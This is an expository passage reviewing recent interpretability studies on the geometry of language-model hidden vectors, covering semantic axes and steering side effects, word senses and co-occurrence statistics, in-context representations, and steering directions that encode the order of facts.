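In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) found that the directions for everyday judgements, such as beautiful or ugly and soft or hard, are not always perpendicular, even when the judgements can vary independently. Steering one can therefore change others. They took hidden vectors for 360 words from the middle layers of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B, and built 32 axes, each by averaging the differences between ten pairs of antonyms. They then compared the results with a survey in which 1,750 Americans had rated the same words on the same scales.

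The words' positions on the axes correlated with the human ratings on every scale, with correlations from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8. When people's ratings on two scales were positively correlated, the corresponding axes also tended to have a high cosine similarity. Three components explained over 45% of the variation among the axes in the small model and over 33% in the large one. If the axes were perpendicular and equal in length, three components would explain 9.4%.

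In the steering test, Kozlowski and Boutyline asked the model which of two antonyms it associated with a word, and moved only the hidden vectors of that word. Moving "piano" from ugly towards beautiful also made the model more likely to call it soft. This side effect was larger for pairs of axes with a higher cosine. The geometry therefore affects the model's answers, although the effects were about ten times weaker in the larger model.

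The theory of the causal inner product predicts these side effects when a researcher steers with unwhitened word differences, so they do not refute it. However, whitening uses the unembedding vectors, and no comparable rule exists for layer 8 of a 3-billion-parameter model.

Word statistics could well produce the angles. Kozlowski and Boutyline cite earlier studies that found meaningful angles between the directions for gender, class and other attributes in word embeddings, which learned only from words near each other. They did not run the survey comparison on such embeddings, so how much the language models add is unknown. Weight tying does not explain the angles, since the smaller Llama ties its weights and the larger one does not.

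### Words with several meanings

A single vector has to combine all the senses of a word. Suppose half the uses of "bass" refer to the fish and half to the instrument. "Lake" occurs near the fish sense ten times as often as chance predicts and near the instrument sense a tenth as often as chance predicts, while the reverse holds for "guitar".

| | PMI with "lake" | PMI with "guitar" |
|---|---|---|
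| Fish | 2.30 | −2.30 |
| Instrument | −2.30 | 2.30 |
| "Bass", all uses counted together | 1.62 | 1.62 |

The ratios for "bass" average to 5.05, and the logarithm of that is 1.62, so the word appears to go with both lakes and guitars. If "bass" were halfway between its senses, both values would be 0. The verb "may" caused a similar problem for the months.

Pair counts can still settle a word's meaning in a sentence. If "lake" is nearby and the two senses of "bass" were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now 10 to 0.1, or 100 to 1, in favour of the fish. A static embedding cannot record this result, but a transformer can use attention to bring information from "lake" into the residual stream at "bass". Separating the senses may therefore require a network that uses context, yet still depend on quite simple statistics.

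Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied how context moves a word's hidden vector in 23 models from six families. In one experiment, they took 40 words, including "course", "major" and "panel", and collected 100 Wikipedia passages for each. Uses of a word that were similar in one model were mostly similar in the others. A measure of similarity between two models' Gram matrices, which is 1 when the matrices match up to scale, stayed above 0.7 for most pairs of models across most layers. Hu and colleagues did not label the uses by sense, so this similarity could reflect the topics of the passages as well as the meanings of the words.

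In another experiment they placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in five others, which asked about aspects such as a word's category or sensory properties. They then subtracted each word's neutral vector from its other five. The vectors of words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, and those of concrete words moved in more uniform directions than those of abstract words. The correlations were modest, between −0.21 and −0.41 for concreteness and direction.

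Hu and colleagues conclude that no single direction dominates these movements, because the strongest component explains at most 15% of their variance. But variance is measured around the average movement, so it leaves out any shift the movements share. Their other measure implies that the movements typically lie 38 to 50 degrees from the average direction, whereas unrelated vectors would lie at about 90 degrees. A shared shift therefore accounts for roughly half of a typical movement's squared length, and individual differences account for the rest.

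Hu and colleagues also compared the language models with word2vec and GloVe, two embeddings based on word co-occurrence. The language models resembled one another much more than they resembled either embedding, and this resemblance fell when the researchers scrambled the words of the prompts. Hu and colleagues infer that co-occurrence cannot explain the shared geometry. The inference is convincing for embeddings that give each word one fixed vector, but the language models may also resemble one another because they received the same prompts and probably learned from overlapping texts, which contain far more information than counts of word pairs. The study includes no intervention, so it does not show whether models use the separation of senses. One could test this by labeling uses of "bass" by sense, moving the vector for a fish use to the instrument cluster, and checking whether the predicted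 next words change accordingly.

### Geometry that comes from the prompt

Some meanings exist only in the prompt. *ICLR* (2025) assigns each word a position on a grid or ring, unrelated to its usual meaning. The prompt contains only sequences in which consecutive words have neighbouring positions. After enough of these sequences, the words' hidden vectors take on the shape of the grid or ring.

The model can get this arrangement from the statistics of the prompt, though not from those of the training text. Words in neighbouring positions occur next to each other in the prompt, so on a ring their co-occurrence counts form a circulant table like the one for the months. The mathematics of co-occurrence may therefore apply to what a model computes while reading, as well as to what it learns in training. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reproduces the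 effect, but the models have difficulty using the resulting representations. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) finds that the geometry in Gemma 2 changes with the kind of task in the prompt.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) gives the clearest example of structure that models use and pair counts cannot explain. Its prompts list invented facts, such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", followed by a question about one of them. Zhou measured how the hidden vector at the end of the prompt changes when the question switches from the first person listed to the second, and averaged this change over many lists. Adding the average to a question about Petra, in a list left out of the average, should make the model answer "amaranth".

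With four facts in each list, Qwen2.5-7B gave the intended answer in 84.1% of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 53.9% and Llama-3.1-8B in 36.2%. Random vectors of the same length produced that answer at most 0.01% of the time. When Zhou instead copied the intended question's hidden state from the same list, the success rates were between 91.9% and 96.9%.

The direction encodes the order of the facts rather than the order of the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but is in the second fact. In at least 96% of such cases, the hidden vector was closer to the typical vector for the fact's position than to the one for the name's position. Directions computed from the question without the facts never produced the intended answer, and those computed from a list of names did so at most 3.9% of the time.

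No table of word pairs contains this direction, because the same vector works even when the names and foods change from list to list. Training on text must still have produced it. In OLMo-2-7B, the vectors for questions first grouped by the person named. By 42 billion tokens they grouped by the order of the facts instead, before the model could answer such questions reliably. The lists are artificial, but the vectors also worked, less often, in short paragraphs with varied verbs and unrelated sentences in between, succeeding in 44.5% of cases for Qwen, 42.4% for Gemma and 14.0% for Llama.
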